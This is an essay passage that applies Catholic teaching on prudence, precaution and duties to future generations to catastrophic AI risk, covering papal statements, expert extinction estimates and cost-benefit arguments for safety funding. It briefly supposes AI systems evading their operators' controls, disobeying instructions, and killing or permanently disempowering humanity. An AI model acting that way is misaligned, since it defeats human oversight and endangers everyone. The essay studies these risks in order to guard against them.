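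Suppose a company has built an AI system far more capable than its last one and could either release it now or test it for another year. Its own scientists put the chance that an immediate release would cause human extinction at one in 100,000, while outside critics put it at one in 1,000. Releasing it now would speed up medical research and save 200,000 people who would otherwise die during the year. For simplicity, assume that the year of testing would certainly find and fix any fatal fault.

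An expected-value reasoner who counts only the 8 billion people now alive gets these results:

| Chance that release causes extinction | Expected deaths from release | Lives saved by not waiting | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (company) | 80,000 | 200,000 | Release |
| 1 in 40,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 | Equal |
| About 1 in 2,000 (average of the two estimates) | 4 million | 200,000 | Test |
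| 1 in 1,000 (critics) | 8 million | 200,000 | Test |

She has to decide which experts to believe. Averaging their estimates isn't neutral, because the average has an effect much closer to that of the critics' figure. If she also counts Riedener's 10¹⁷ future lives, she should test even if the risk is only one in 500 billion. The 200,000 patients then hardly affect the calculation, and her decision depends almost entirely on whether waiting removes more risk of extinction than it adds, perhaps by letting a careless rival release a similar system first.

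Under Francis's precautionary rule, the company needs to know whether objective information points to irreversible harm. It doesn't have to choose between the two estimates or guess how many people will ever live. If the system had repeatedly evaded its operators' controls during trials, the company would have to wait until it could show that a release was safe. If critics could only describe what might conceivably happen, the rule would not apply and the company could go ahead, though a longtermist might still want it to wait.

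Prudence requires more knowledge, but of a different kind. The head of the company would ask what the release is for, what went wrong last time, what critics have noticed that her own staff missed, and whether she could withdraw the system afterwards. She might release it only to a few hospital laboratories and decide beforehand which results would make her shut it down. An expected-value reasoner could also choose this plan, but only after somebody had thought of it, which is the work of counsel. A disadvantage of prudence is that two prudent people with the same facts may decide differently.

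Both procedures give less guidance on the donor's choice. The precautionary rule applies to whoever proposes a dangerous project, and the donor is not proposing one. Under prudence, she can support AI safety if she has good evidence that a particular group's work is useful, but the size of the future cannot make up for a lack of such evidence.

### Vatican statements on catastrophic risk

In *Antiqua et nova* (January 2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, two Vatican departments report that some AI researchers see an "existential risk" in technology that might threaten the survival of whole regions or of humanity. The departments write that this danger "demands serious attention". The passage comes in a discussion of weapons, so they mainly mean machines that kill in war.

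In *Quo vadis, humanitas?*, published in March 2026, the International Theological Commission, which advises the pope, warns that artificial general intelligence could have consequences that "risk escaping human control". William Jones of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, quotes the warning in the American magazine Compact. The commission makes the warning conditional on people consciously weakening or giving up parts of their own intelligence, so it is describing people surrendering power more than machines seizing it.

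*Almost a Blasphemy* (2026), a Commonweal essay reprinted by Catholic Outlook, goes further. It argues that the commission fears only that people will come to believe AI can or should replace humanity, not that AI really will. This is a plausible account of the document's emphasis, but it doesn't address the sentence about losing control, since a machine could do irreparable damage without being equal to humans.

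*Magnifica Humanitas* followed in May, and two critics faulted it for leaving out catastrophic risk from AI. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026) objects that Leo neither mentions artificial general intelligence nor acknowledges the catastrophic risks that leading scientists see in it, and compares the encyclical unfavourably with *Antiqua et nova*. In *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström praises much of the encyclical but calls it "bizarre" that such a wide-ranging document never discusses existential risk. He thinks the omission suggests to readers that the risk is too remote to deserve attention.

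Häggström looks for the explanation in paragraph 99, where Leo XIV writes that AI systems only imitate some functions of human intelligence and do not understand what they produce. Häggström thinks this view leads easily to the assumption that they could never threaten humanity's position. He considers this mistaken but coherent for a pope, who believes that people have souls as well as brains.

Leo doesn't take that step in the encyclical. One paragraph earlier, he writes that AI systems are "cultivated" more than built and that even their designers have only a limited understanding of how they work. The step would be bad reasoning, for the reason Wohlever Sánchez gave about unconscious machines. A reader commenting on an article by one of the Vatican's advisers adds that even if people have souls and machines don't, nobody knows exactly what souls do, so the difference sets no limit on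 what machines can do. Jones explains the Vatican's general reticence more simply, as a wish to avoid being contradicted by later developments.

Leo has since been more explicit. On 28 September 2026, on the flight home from France, a reporter asked him what the United States and China should do to prevent AI from posing catastrophic risks to humanity, according to The New Indian Express' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'*. He defended the experts who had raised concerns and said the Vatican was looking for ways to ensure that AI never reaches a point where it "could destroy humanity or remove humanity from the conversation". Angelus News' *Pope Leo urges action on AI dangers but not in 'panic mode'* adds that he was "relatively optimistic" and sleeping at night. Remarks to reporters have much less authority than an encyclical, but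 these show that he does not regard the danger as fantasy.

On 30 October the Pontifical Academy for Life and the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers to the Vatican. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the meeting that leading developers are trying to build superhuman machines and admit that success would carry a large probability of killing everyone, according to *Ватиканът събра водещи световни експерти по изкуствен интелект* in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. Without estimating any probability, Leo XIV (2026) said in his address, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita (30 ottobre 2026)*, that a reliable system serving people is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control.

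An expected-value reasoner could not accept that as a general rule, because a powerful system might do enough good to justify some risk of losing control. Its advantage as a precautionary rule is that people who disagree about the odds can support it. In *Report from the Vatican*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) endorsed all five points of the address, although he is best known for arguing that the industry exaggerates what its systems can do.

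### Slowing down, and stopping

In paragraph 106 of the encyclical, Leo XIV defends "even, at times, a slower pace in adopting AI" as responsible care for humanity, because laws and institutions develop more slowly than the technology. In the next paragraph he asks for politics that is "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating", so that communities can still take part and ask questions. The New Indian Express says the encyclical calls for a slowdown of AI, but the text is more guarded. The first passage is about how quickly people adopt AI, not how quickly companies develop it, and the second is about governments having the power to slow things down, whether or not they use it.

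He has kept to this position since. In August he told Catholic politicians that their task was "not to hinder innovation but to guide it wisely", in Leo XIV (2026), *Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Meeting*. In October he spoke of a responsibility to guide, change and, when necessary, reject applications of AI. He also warned that people who see AI development only as a race may think of nothing but the finish line. Aquinas calls this fault precipitation and compares it to rushing down from thought to action without using the steps between, such as memory and willingness to take advice. In these remarks, Leo does not call for a general pause in building more powerful systems.

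In *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, Paolo Benanti, a friar who advises the Vatican on AI, writes that developers of superintelligence must not proceed without clear public consent and a broad, verified scientific consensus that they can build it safely and controllably. This applies Francis's reversed burden of proof to AI, but with a somewhat more practical standard, since scientists may reach a consensus about a system they can't prove harmless. Benanti's conditions come from an opinion article and are not Church teaching.

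Jones thinks the Church could help make superintelligence taboo, as it helped do with human cloning around the turn of the millennium. The cloning case shows that a moral consensus can restrain scientists, but few companies stood to make money from cloning people, and no government feared that a rival would do it first. The Church may have more immediate influence through its investments. The American bishops have updated their investment guidelines to exclude companies whose AI fails to safeguard human dignity, according to WFTV's *US Catholic bishops' new AI task force urges regulation and worker protections*, though the concerns reported there are about jobs and young people, not extinction.

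### The risks of waiting

The best-known objection to precaution is in the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argues that there are risks on every side, so a principle that forbids risky steps forbids everything, including precaution. For example, an agency that holds back a new drug until it is sure of the side effects protects some patients but lets others die of the disease. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others.

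In the example of the launch, the overlooked people are the 200,000 patients. The council's version of the principle takes them into account, because it already requires officials to examine the risks of doing nothing. Francis's version is more open to the charge of overlooking them, though the Rio Declaration, which he cites, asks only for cost-effective measures. Someone who prefers Francis's rule can reply that a company can end a delay whenever it likes but cannot reverse an extinction. The patients' deaths are also irreversible, but the harm from a year's delay has a limit, and the company can still release the system afterward.

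Sunstein himself accepts a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophes. He thinks regulators may reasonably guard against a catastrophe whose probability nobody can estimate, provided they consider the downsides and don't create a comparable danger. Many people who oppose a pause in AI think it would fail the last condition. They say that if one company or country waits, a less careful one will build powerful AI first, or a dictatorship will gain a lasting advantage. When pausing and continuing might both end in catastrophe, precaution doesn't help regulators choose between them.

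This objection loses much of its force if everyone waits, which is one reason Leo's October address matters more than its general tone suggests. He called the lack of effective international institutions perhaps the most urgent problem, since the ethical principles are already largely known. Institutions able to bind the rivals would make it much safer for each of them to delay. Until such institutions exist, a company that waits alone has to judge whether its restraint makes the world safer, and it needs more than precaution to do so.

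The reversed burden of proof is less unusual than critics suggest, since makers of drugs and airliners already have to show that their products are acceptably safe before selling them. Their regulators don't require proof that nothing can go wrong. For airliners, the usual standard is that any catastrophic failure must be extremely improbable, about one in a billion per flight hour. If regulators required AI developers to show that their systems are safe in a similar way, they would also need a numerical threshold for acceptable risk.

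### Estimates that nobody writes down

A second objection is that prudence and precaution rely on probabilities without stating them. A company head who tests for a year, knowing that 200,000 patients will die in that time, seems to be acting as if the chance of extinction were higher than one in 40,000. If she says she made no estimate, a defender of expected value will reply that she made one without noticing.

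Her choice reveals that figure only if she regards a death her company causes as no worse than a death from disease that it fails to prevent. If she thinks recklessly killing people is much worse, she might reasonably wait when the risk is one in a million. So nobody can infer her estimate from her decision. The defender of expected value is right, however, that she must have some idea of the odds. Foresight about uncertain events requires it, and Aquinas never suggests that prudent people can do without it. But they can refuse to treat a guess as a measurement or to base a decision on multiplication alone.

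A third objection, which is harder to answer, is that claims of prudence are difficult to check. Critics can dispute a company's published estimate of one in 100,000, and anyone can check the record of forecasters who state many probabilities. Critics have much less to examine when a company claims only to have acted prudently. Aquinas recognized that prudence can be convincingly imitated, and he described a robber skilled at finding ways to rob as having a false kind of prudence.

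Probability estimates are less useful for extinction than for other risks because they are harder to check. Another year of survival is compatible with both estimates in the example, and if the extinction the critics fear happened, nobody would be left to record it. Auditors could still check the company's smaller predictions, such as how often the system will disobey instructions during trials. They could also examine how the company made its decision, including whom it consulted, whether it heard from dissenting staff, and which results would have stopped the launch.

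In October, Leo asked for something like this: shared standards, independent oversight, and decisions that outsiders can examine and challenge, with remedies for any harm. Extinction, the gravest risk, has no remedy, so outsiders have to examine that risk before launch. A prudent company head has no reason to leave out her own probability estimate. She can write it down, explain how much weight she gave it, and let the auditors question both.

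## Duties to future generations without adding up lives

A company that lets auditors question its risk estimate still needs a reason to care about future generations. Recent popes have offered one they call intergenerational solidarity, the duty of each generation to those that come after it. This duty doesn't depend on how many people will live in the future.

### A gift on loan

Francis (2015), in *Laudato si'*, extends the common good to future generations. He argues that people received the world as a gift they neither made nor earned. It "also belongs to those who will follow us", so a generation that uses it up takes something from the other owners. He therefore calls solidarity with later generations "a basic question of justice" and denies that it is optional. He also cites the bishops of Portugal, who wrote that the environment is on loan to each generation, which must hand it on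 to the next. On this view, ruining the environment wrongs later generations, even though a mere failure to be generous may wrong nobody.

Benedict XVI (2009) had already said much of this in *Caritas in Veritate*. He asked for "inter-generational justice" in development projects and described a "grave duty to hand the earth on" in a condition that lets later generations live on it worthily and keep cultivating it. He also wanted those who use up shared resources to pay the full cost themselves.

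*Our Common Home belongs to all Generations* (Agius, 2021) traces the idea further back, quoting Paul VI, who wrote in 1972 that his generation had to prepare "a hospitable earth for future generations". Emmanuel Agius, a moral theologian at the University of Malta who has worked on the subject since *The rights of future generations* (1986), thinks Catholic social teaching has widened in stages. It first addressed conflicts between classes, then between rich and poor nations and, since the early 1980s, between generations. On his account, the option for the poor now includes unborn generations, who have no voice and live "downstream" in time from other people's decisions.

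In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV cites Benedict and extends the duty to computing. He compares the "digital ecosystem" to the natural one because people can preserve or exploit it, and share or monopolise it. He concludes that anyone who makes decisions about data, algorithms, platforms or AI must consider all peoples and future generations, as well as the few who benefit immediately. He adds that solidarity requires people to forgo some immediate benefits, including those of digital consumption, so that others will have opportunities later, and that development is not truly human if it shifts its burdens onto others.

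The comparison is imperfect, since companies built these systems and people did not inherit them as they did rivers and forests. But developers train them on what earlier generations wrote, which no company can claim to have made. Later generations will also inherit the effects of AI, whoever owns it.

### Why the size of the future hardly matters

Suppose humanity will last another thousand years under one forecast and another billion under a second, with 10 billion people alive throughout. A longtermist who adds up future lives would value the same reduction in extinction risk a million times more under the second forecast. On Francis's account, people alive today owe future generations a habitable earth under either forecast, and they would owe it even if only one more generation were to come.

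The number of future people still has some role. If the next generation will be twice as large, it will need more water and farmland, so the present one must conserve more. But the duty to hand these resources on doesn't become twice as important.

The idea of a common heritage supports duties to future generations without adding up lives. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed that nobody should be allowed to appropriate the deep seabed. States would manage it for all mankind, share the benefits, use it only for peaceful purposes and conserve it for later generations. Agius, in *The Concept of the 'Common Heritage of Mankind'*, finds an older form of this idea in the Church Fathers and Aquinas, who held that God meant the goods of the earth for everyone's use and that private owners hold them partly in trust. Gregory the Great wrote that people who give necessities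 to the needy "return to them their own". Agius concludes that everyone, present and future, has a right not to be excluded from the common resources. People respect this right by leaving enough for whoever is born, and they wouldn't respect it more by increasing the number of people born.

It is less clear how far ahead the duty reaches. Agius argues that Francis means the far-distant future, which another theologian, Richard Miller, calls "the deep future". But he admits that the wording is sometimes ambiguous and that Francis often writes about this century and children who are now growing up. This nearer focus fits the image of a loan better, because each generation hands the earth to the next. Only harms that skip generations, such as buried waste that leaks after ten thousand years, require people to look much further ahead.

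The theologian Rachel Muers argues in *Living for the Future* (2008) that taking future generations seriously means rethinking how people do ethics, not just extending an existing framework to cover more people. According to Shatzer's review of the book, Muers interprets the biblical bans on child sacrifice as concerning a practice that kills children and also binds the survivors to a way of life in which such deaths are normal. Muers takes from the German theologian Dietrich Bonhoeffer the idea of responsibility as standing in someone else's place, as Jesus does for humanity. She also uses the image of a pregnant woman, whose own health matters to the child, to argue that a healthy future depends on the health of people now.

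Muers regards human beings as subjects who determine value, not as objects that have it. If she is right, nobody can add up the value of future lives on behalf of the people who will live them, but present people can leave the future open. She argues from this that people should not change the human genome in ways that take away their descendants' freedom. Like Benedict's argument about freedom, this counts against building values, even good ones, into AI systems that later people couldn't alter. Shatzer accepts her point about the genome but notes that a similar openness about scripture conflicts with the wish to pass on firm doctrine. Catholics would have the same difficulty, so they can't hold that everything people inherit should be open to revision.

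### When nobody is left to receive it

If everyone alive freely decided to have no children, and the last of them died peacefully and left the forests and rivers in perfect condition, Francis's argument from justice would give no reason to think they had done wrong. He argues that the world also belongs to "those who will follow us", and in this case nobody would follow them.

Secular versions of the duty also fail to show that people must bring future generations into existence. *The ethics of intergenerational relationships* (2020) argues that people have obligations to future generations only because those generations are their descendants or successors. It traces these obligations to three sources: parents' concern for their children, including future ones, a community's desire to pass on its heritage, and the ties between citizens of a state that spans generations. The desire to pass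 on a heritage comes closest to a reason for having successors at all, since someone must be there to receive it, but wanting successors does not oblige people to have them.

Francis hints at another answer when he writes that "our own dignity" is at stake, and that the question concerns the ultimate meaning of people's time on earth. He doesn't develop the idea, but it suggests a duty to God, or to ourselves, that could hold even if no one came after us.

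The gap matters little in a sudden catastrophe. If an AI system killed everyone in 2050, it would kill children who are growing up now, who already have a claim to the earth. It matters more if humanity fades away painlessly, and it matters to anyone who thinks extinction is terrible mainly because 10¹⁷ people would never be born.

### Riedener's three arguments

Riedener gives a reason why extinction would be wrong even if nobody were left to complain, which the argument from justice does not. He considers humanity as a single agent that might cause its own extinction and leave no other intelligence behind. He draws three arguments from Aquinas and thinks Christians can accept them even if they reject much else in Aquinas.

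Aquinas finds God's plan in human inclinations, such as the one to have and raise children. He treats procreation as a duty that people hold collectively, so individuals may leave it to others. But Riedener argues that if humanity destroyed itself, it would fail as a whole. It would also fail in every respect, because people have to be alive to seek the truth or do anything else, and it would have no second chance.

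The next argument concerns pride, which Aquinas considers the most grievous sin and defines as aiming higher than one's proper place. In most extinction scenarios, people would die because of a technology they thought they could control, such as nuclear weapons, an engineered disease or AI. Their overconfidence would result in the kind of decision about life and death that Aquinas reserves to God. Leo XIV opens his encyclical on AI with a similar warning, though not about extinction. He contrasts the builders of the Tower of Babel, who wanted to make a name for themselves, with Nehemiah, who rebuilt the walls of Jerusalem by giving each family a section. He calls the builders of projects like Babel "lords of towers destined for ruin".

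Riedener's remaining argument is about what the universe would lose without human beings. According to Aquinas, they are the only bodily creatures made in God's image, because only they can know him. For a standard utilitarian, Riedener writes, a world of flourishing societies differs only in degree from a world whose sole inhabitant is a lizard enjoying the sun, but for Aquinas the two differ in kind.

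None of these arguments requires adding up lives. The species would miss its natural end, and creation would lose the image of God, whether the future would have held 10 billion people or 10¹⁷. When discussing pride, Riedener does mention that extinction might prevent lives "by the million billions", but people who wiped themselves out on a planet that was already dying would show just as much pride.

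The argument from natural inclination is the least secure. Riedener acknowledges that Saint Paul seems to have thought it best if everyone were celibate. Augustine is a harder case, because in *On the Good of Marriage* he considers what would happen to the human race if everyone abstained from sex, and wishes that everyone would, out of pure love, so that the City of God would fill up sooner and the world would end faster. One of Aquinas's main authorities therefore thought that humanity could end in holiness. Pride is a better basis for the case against an AI catastrophe, since holiness would not be anyone's motive for building a machine that killed everyone.

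### Whether God would allow it

Some believers think God will never let humanity die out, so nobody needs to guard against it. Riedener replies that a Christian may believe that whatever happens on the roads has some place in God's plan, and may take comfort in that, but she still stops at red lights and checks her brakes. Roser has suggested that faith justifies giving up some control. Riedener finds this unstable, since it might mean that Christians could reasonably check their brakes half as often as atheists.

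An objector can reply that God would not allow human extinction, even though he allows other miseries. God promised Noah that a flood would never again destroy all life, and Christ's sacrifice might seem wasted if humanity wiped itself out two thousand years later. Riedener answers that God has allowed every known misery, so he might allow this one too. He also points to the Book of Revelation, in which the nations gather for war just before earth and heaven vanish.

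This use of scripture is unconvincing. In Revelation, fire from heaven destroys the armies, so the nations don't kill one another off. Christians also profess in the creed that Christ will come to judge the living and the dead, which suggests that some people will still be alive. A believer can therefore be fairly confident that humanity won't die out before the end, but not that it will avoid disasters that leave a few survivors.

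The example of the brakes is much stronger, and it helps answer Brennan's objection that if God is certain to prevent extinction, working against it makes no difference. Recklessness is wrong even when it does no harm. A driver who runs a red light does wrong even if an angel prevents the crash, and a company that risks everyone's lives does wrong even if God always prevents the disaster. Belief in providence therefore doesn't weaken the charge of pride, but it does weaken Riedener's other two arguments, because they describe what would be bad about an extinction that actually happened.

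### Good intentions and distant dangers

Riedener compares developers who say they never meant to kill anybody to a lecturer who speeds over a pedestrian crossing to reach a faculty meeting on time. Aquinas holds that someone who kills by accident, without having taken due care, is in a sense guilty of homicide. The doctrine of double effect doesn't excuse the lecturer either, because the good he wants is too small to justify the danger and he could get it more safely. Riedener thinks the same is true of dangerous technologies, since research, treaties and AI safety work would reduce the risk without giving up much of the benefit. This is plausible for safety research but much less so for a long halt in development, which could delay new medicines.

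To make this reply, Riedener has to correct Aquinas, who thought that bad consequences do not make an act worse if they follow from it only accidentally and rarely. Riedener says this can't be right, because it is wrong to throw stones off a cliff even if they kill a passer-by only 5 per cent of the time. He says that Aquinas "lacked the concept of expected value" and that people would now interpret the doctrine in terms of it or something related.

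This brings back some of the arithmetic that his three arguments avoid. If losing humanity is worse in kind than any other loss, and every probability of it counts, then a one-in-100-million chance of preventing it could outweigh everything else a person might do. Riedener can avoid that result by relying on the standard of due care, which drivers can meet by driving carefully rather than staying at home.

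The remaining objection is that extinction is more remote than poverty. Riedener accepts that charity may favour those who are close, but he does not regard avoiding extinction as charity. He compares it to the duty not to kill, since an act that will kill someone in a thousand years is just as wrong as one that will kill someone next month. Philosophers call this a perfect duty, meaning that people can't discharge it by doing good elsewhere. He concludes that Christians have reason to give money to reduce extinction risk even if this leaves them considerably less for traditional charity.

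The conclusion does not follow for the donor, because she isn't building anything dangerous. A speeding driver has a perfect duty to brake, but a bystander who could stop him has only a duty to help, which competes with her other duties to help. Riedener says he is asking what humanity, not any individual, ought to do, yet he ends by advising Christians where to send their money. His argument applies best to developers, their investors and the governments that could restrain them.

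### If machines take our place

Riedener excludes cases in which another intelligence succeeds humanity, and so leaves out much of what people fear from AI. He leaves open whether people who turned themselves into machines would miss their natural end or fulfil it by perfecting their ingenuity, and whether the universe would lose its most valuable part or gain a better form of reason.

A violent takeover is easier to judge than a voluntary transformation. If machines killed their makers, the charge of pride would fit at least as well as in the cases Riedener discusses, because people would have lost control of something they built to serve them. How much the universe lost would depend on what the machines were like. Since Aquinas bases the image of God on intellect, a machine that understood might seem to preserve it. Most Catholics would deny this, because they believe that God creates each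 human soul directly and, as Leo writes, that present AI systems do not understand what they produce. For them, a planet of unconscious machines would be worse than the lizard's planet, because the lizard can feel.

In another scenario, machines or their owners hold power permanently and people live on as dependants. Two of Riedener's arguments don't apply here, because humanity survives. Intergenerational solidarity does apply, because later generations inherit a world in which they have no say. Leo writes that "Each generation inherits the task of shaping its own era", and these generations could not carry it out.

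### What to give up, and for which danger

Benedict's standard limits how much people must sacrifice for the future. They have to leave an earth that their successors can worthily inhabit and cultivate, but beyond that they don't have to impoverish themselves to make later generations richer still. Strong longtermism has no such limit, since a larger or happier future is always worth more.

The standard is vaguer about risk, because neither Benedict nor Francis says how sure a generation must be that it will hand the world on safely. Small risks accumulate. If each generation accepted a 1 per cent chance of ruining the earth, the earth would have only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred generations, even though each generation could say it had been careful. A longtermist would notice this problem sooner than someone who thinks only about the next generation.

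Francis doesn't rank the dangers. He thinks the mindset that prevents action on global warming also prevents action on poverty. After urging people to think of future generations, he reminds them of today's poor, "whose life on this earth is brief and who cannot keep on waiting". According to Agius, one question that *Laudato si'* doesn't straightforwardly answer is whose interests should come first when people can foresee harm to the living but are less certain of harm to later generations. Donors face nearly the same question, which the principle of solidarity doesn't answer.

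Solidarity gives some guidance about who should deal with which danger. As a duty of justice, it falls most heavily on those doing the damage, so citizens of rich, high-emitting countries should make climate change a high priority, just as AI companies should start with their own systems. On Riedener's arguments, AI would generally take priority over climate change, as it does for longtermists, because warming that left survivors would not end the species. Responsibility for the damage is the better guide for most people, since it tells them what they themselves ought to do. But it gives no guidance on dangers that nobody causes, such as an asteroid. Riedener still thinks that letting an asteroid wipe out humanity would be a large moral failure, though perhaps a lesser one than self-destruction.

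### A Catholic who fears AI

In *Hope for an AI doomer*, published in the *National Catholic Reporter*, Scott Hurd applies Francis's encyclical to AI. Hurd considers generative AI an existential threat, though he cannot quite agree with people who call the danger total. He argues that climate change and AI are alike because in both cases a few people and multinational companies hold the power and technology changes faster than people can adapt. He pairs Francis's call for stronger international institutions with proposals by OpenAI's leaders for an international regulator. He also quotes Francis's remark about today's poor to criticize effective altruists, who he thinks amass wealth to build a utopian future instead of relieving present suffering.

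Hurd claims too much when he finds "papal validation" for his fears in Francis's statement that "Doomsday predictions can no longer be met with irony or disdain." Francis was writing about consumption and environmental damage, and he pointed to catastrophes that were already happening. Hurd relies largely on technology executives' remarks and on a poll in which 42 per cent of chief executives thought AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years, but running a company does not make anyone an expert on that question. Leo has since asked Catholics neither to condone "naïve enthusiasms" nor to "fuel unfounded fears".

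The stronger part of Hurd's argument doesn't depend on the poll. If a few companies endanger everyone who comes after them for their own gain, they do what Francis condemned, and this is unjust even if the harm is much less likely than Hurd fears.

Hurd is less persuasive when he cites Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive who has cautioned people against having children because of the dangers of AI. Hurd thinks this echoes Francis's question about what kind of world to leave to children who are now growing up. But Francis was asking how to look after the world for those children, and he assumed that more children would come after them. Any one couple could follow Gawdat's advice without wronging later generations. If everyone followed it to avoid the risk of extinction, humanity would die out anyway, and on Riedener's account it would still have failed in what God made it for.

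## Whether concern about AI catastrophe needs longtermism

Hurd worries about children growing up now, and his concern doesn't depend on how many people will be alive in the year 3000. Whether a concern like his can justify as much as longtermists ask for depends first on how large the danger is within the next few decades.

### Current estimates of the risk

The most recent large survey comes from AI Impacts, which has questioned published AI researchers since 2016. It collected the answers in December 2024 and released them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, researchers put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 18.3 per cent. In the 2023 round the median was 5 per cent. Only about a tenth of the nearly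 20,000 people invited replied, and researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom* reports that a quarter of respondents put the chance at 1 per cent or less and a quarter put it at 25 per cent or more.

The question has no deadline and includes outcomes in which nobody dies but machines rule humanity permanently. Forecasts of deaths by a fixed date are much lower. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute put the probability of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2050, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

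The wording probably explains part of the gap. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models and got a median of 10 per cent. He thinks the answers likely echo the models' training data, including published expert polls, and developers' alignment choices, and he doesn't regard them as independent judgements. The Forecasting Research Institute also uses language models to forecast, but asks them about specific losses by specific dates. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that their forecasts give AI under a 0.5 per cent chance of killing roughly a billion people by 2030 and under a 5 per cent chance by 2050.

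Estimates of the likelihood of catastrophe are higher when the threshold for catastrophe is lower. In an MIT-led study published in June 2026, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The threshold was a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

People inside the industry have given some of the highest figures. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. *Will AI kill us all* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at about 50 per cent with no date. It also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI said 70 per cent within three years if nobody regulates or slows the technology, which is more than two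 hundred times the expert panel's figure for roughly the same years. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave no number but spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon (reported in Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

Such statements can become more definite as others repeat them. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, a 25 per cent estimate of human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes a broader statement from him, a 10 to 25 per cent chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization".

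Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, calls an estimate of 10 per cent "not unreasonable" but adds that nobody knows how to make a sensible one. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of such estimates, because no validated method produces them. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute says that scientific claims have to be falsifiable "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments". These are good reasons not to base policy on the difference between 5 and 15 per cent. They are weaker objections to an argument that only requires the risk to exceed some low threshold, although somebody still has to judge that it does.

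### What a government would pay for the living

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, offer an argument of this kind. They count only American lives and use the ordinary cost-benefit analysis that American agencies apply to road safety:

1. For the next century, Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at 10 per cent and from engineered pandemics at 3 per cent, and the risk of full-scale nuclear war at 5 per cent. Together these give at least 17 per cent, or about 1.85 per cent per decade.
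2. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. An American's chance of dying in one this decade is then about 1 per cent, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.
3. A package of vaccines, disease monitoring, arms control and AI safety research would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They judge that it would lower the risk by at least 0.1 of a percentage point.
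4. That saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation.
5. At $7 million per statistical life, the lowest official figure for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounted at 7 per cent a year for ten years, the sum falls to $646 billion, still well above the cost.

About 80 per cent of the benefit goes to Americans already alive, so the package passes even if nobody else counts.

The third step is the weakest. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about our own, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar but don't derive the figure. The AI part of the package needs a much smaller reduction in risk. They think AI safety and governance might cost up to $10 billion, which by their method pays for itself if it cuts the risk by about 0.0015 of a percentage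 point. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $10 billion would cut it by 0.01 of a point. A sixth of that would be enough, provided the catastrophes averted were lethal ones within the decade.

A Catholic can accept most of this. A government may look after its own citizens first, and if dignity is understood as a limit, the value of a statistical life only measures what people will pay for their own safety. But people with less money can pay less. If every country used the method, it would assign the lowest values to the lives of the poor, and the option for the poor gives Catholics a reason to object to that.

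Shulman and Thornley also share the religious critics' complaint that the usual longtermist argument goes too far. They think a government that regarded the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss would have to cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for things like sealed underground colonies whose residents could rebuild civilisation, and that voters would vote it out of office. They advise longtermists to support cost-benefit analysis in politics, and to persuade people to pay willingly for precautions beyond what that analysis justifies.

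### The donor's choice when the danger is near

A higher risk of extinction does not in itself improve the donor's second option. If only people now alive count, reducing the risk by one millionth of a percentage point saves fewer than 100 lives in expectation, whether the risk is 1 per cent or 50 per cent. The level of risk does matter if her money cuts it by a given proportion, as safety research might.

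At Greaves and MacAskill's rate, by which $1 billion averts 1 per cent of AI catastrophes, the $4 million that would save the thousand removes 0.004 per cent of the risk. For the 8.3 billion people now alive, that gives:

| Chance that AI kills everyone within decades | Reduction bought by $4 million, in millionths of a percentage point | Present lives saved in expectation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4 | 330 |
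| 0.3% | 12 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 40 | 3,300 |
| 10% | 400 | 33,000 |

The two gifts are equal at about 0.3 per cent. Above that, a donor who reasons by expected value can ignore the far future and still choose AI safety.

The threshold depends on the assumptions. If the disaster killed only a tenth of humanity, the threshold would be 3 per cent, which is above the expert panel's 2 per cent by 2050. If the donor counts years of life, and the thousand are small children with sixty years ahead of them while the average person has forty, it rises to about 0.45 per cent. It is most sensitive to the share of catastrophes the money averts, which nobody has measured. If $1 billion averted only 0.01 per cent of them, the risk would have to be 30 per cent before benefits to people alive today could justify the second option on their own.

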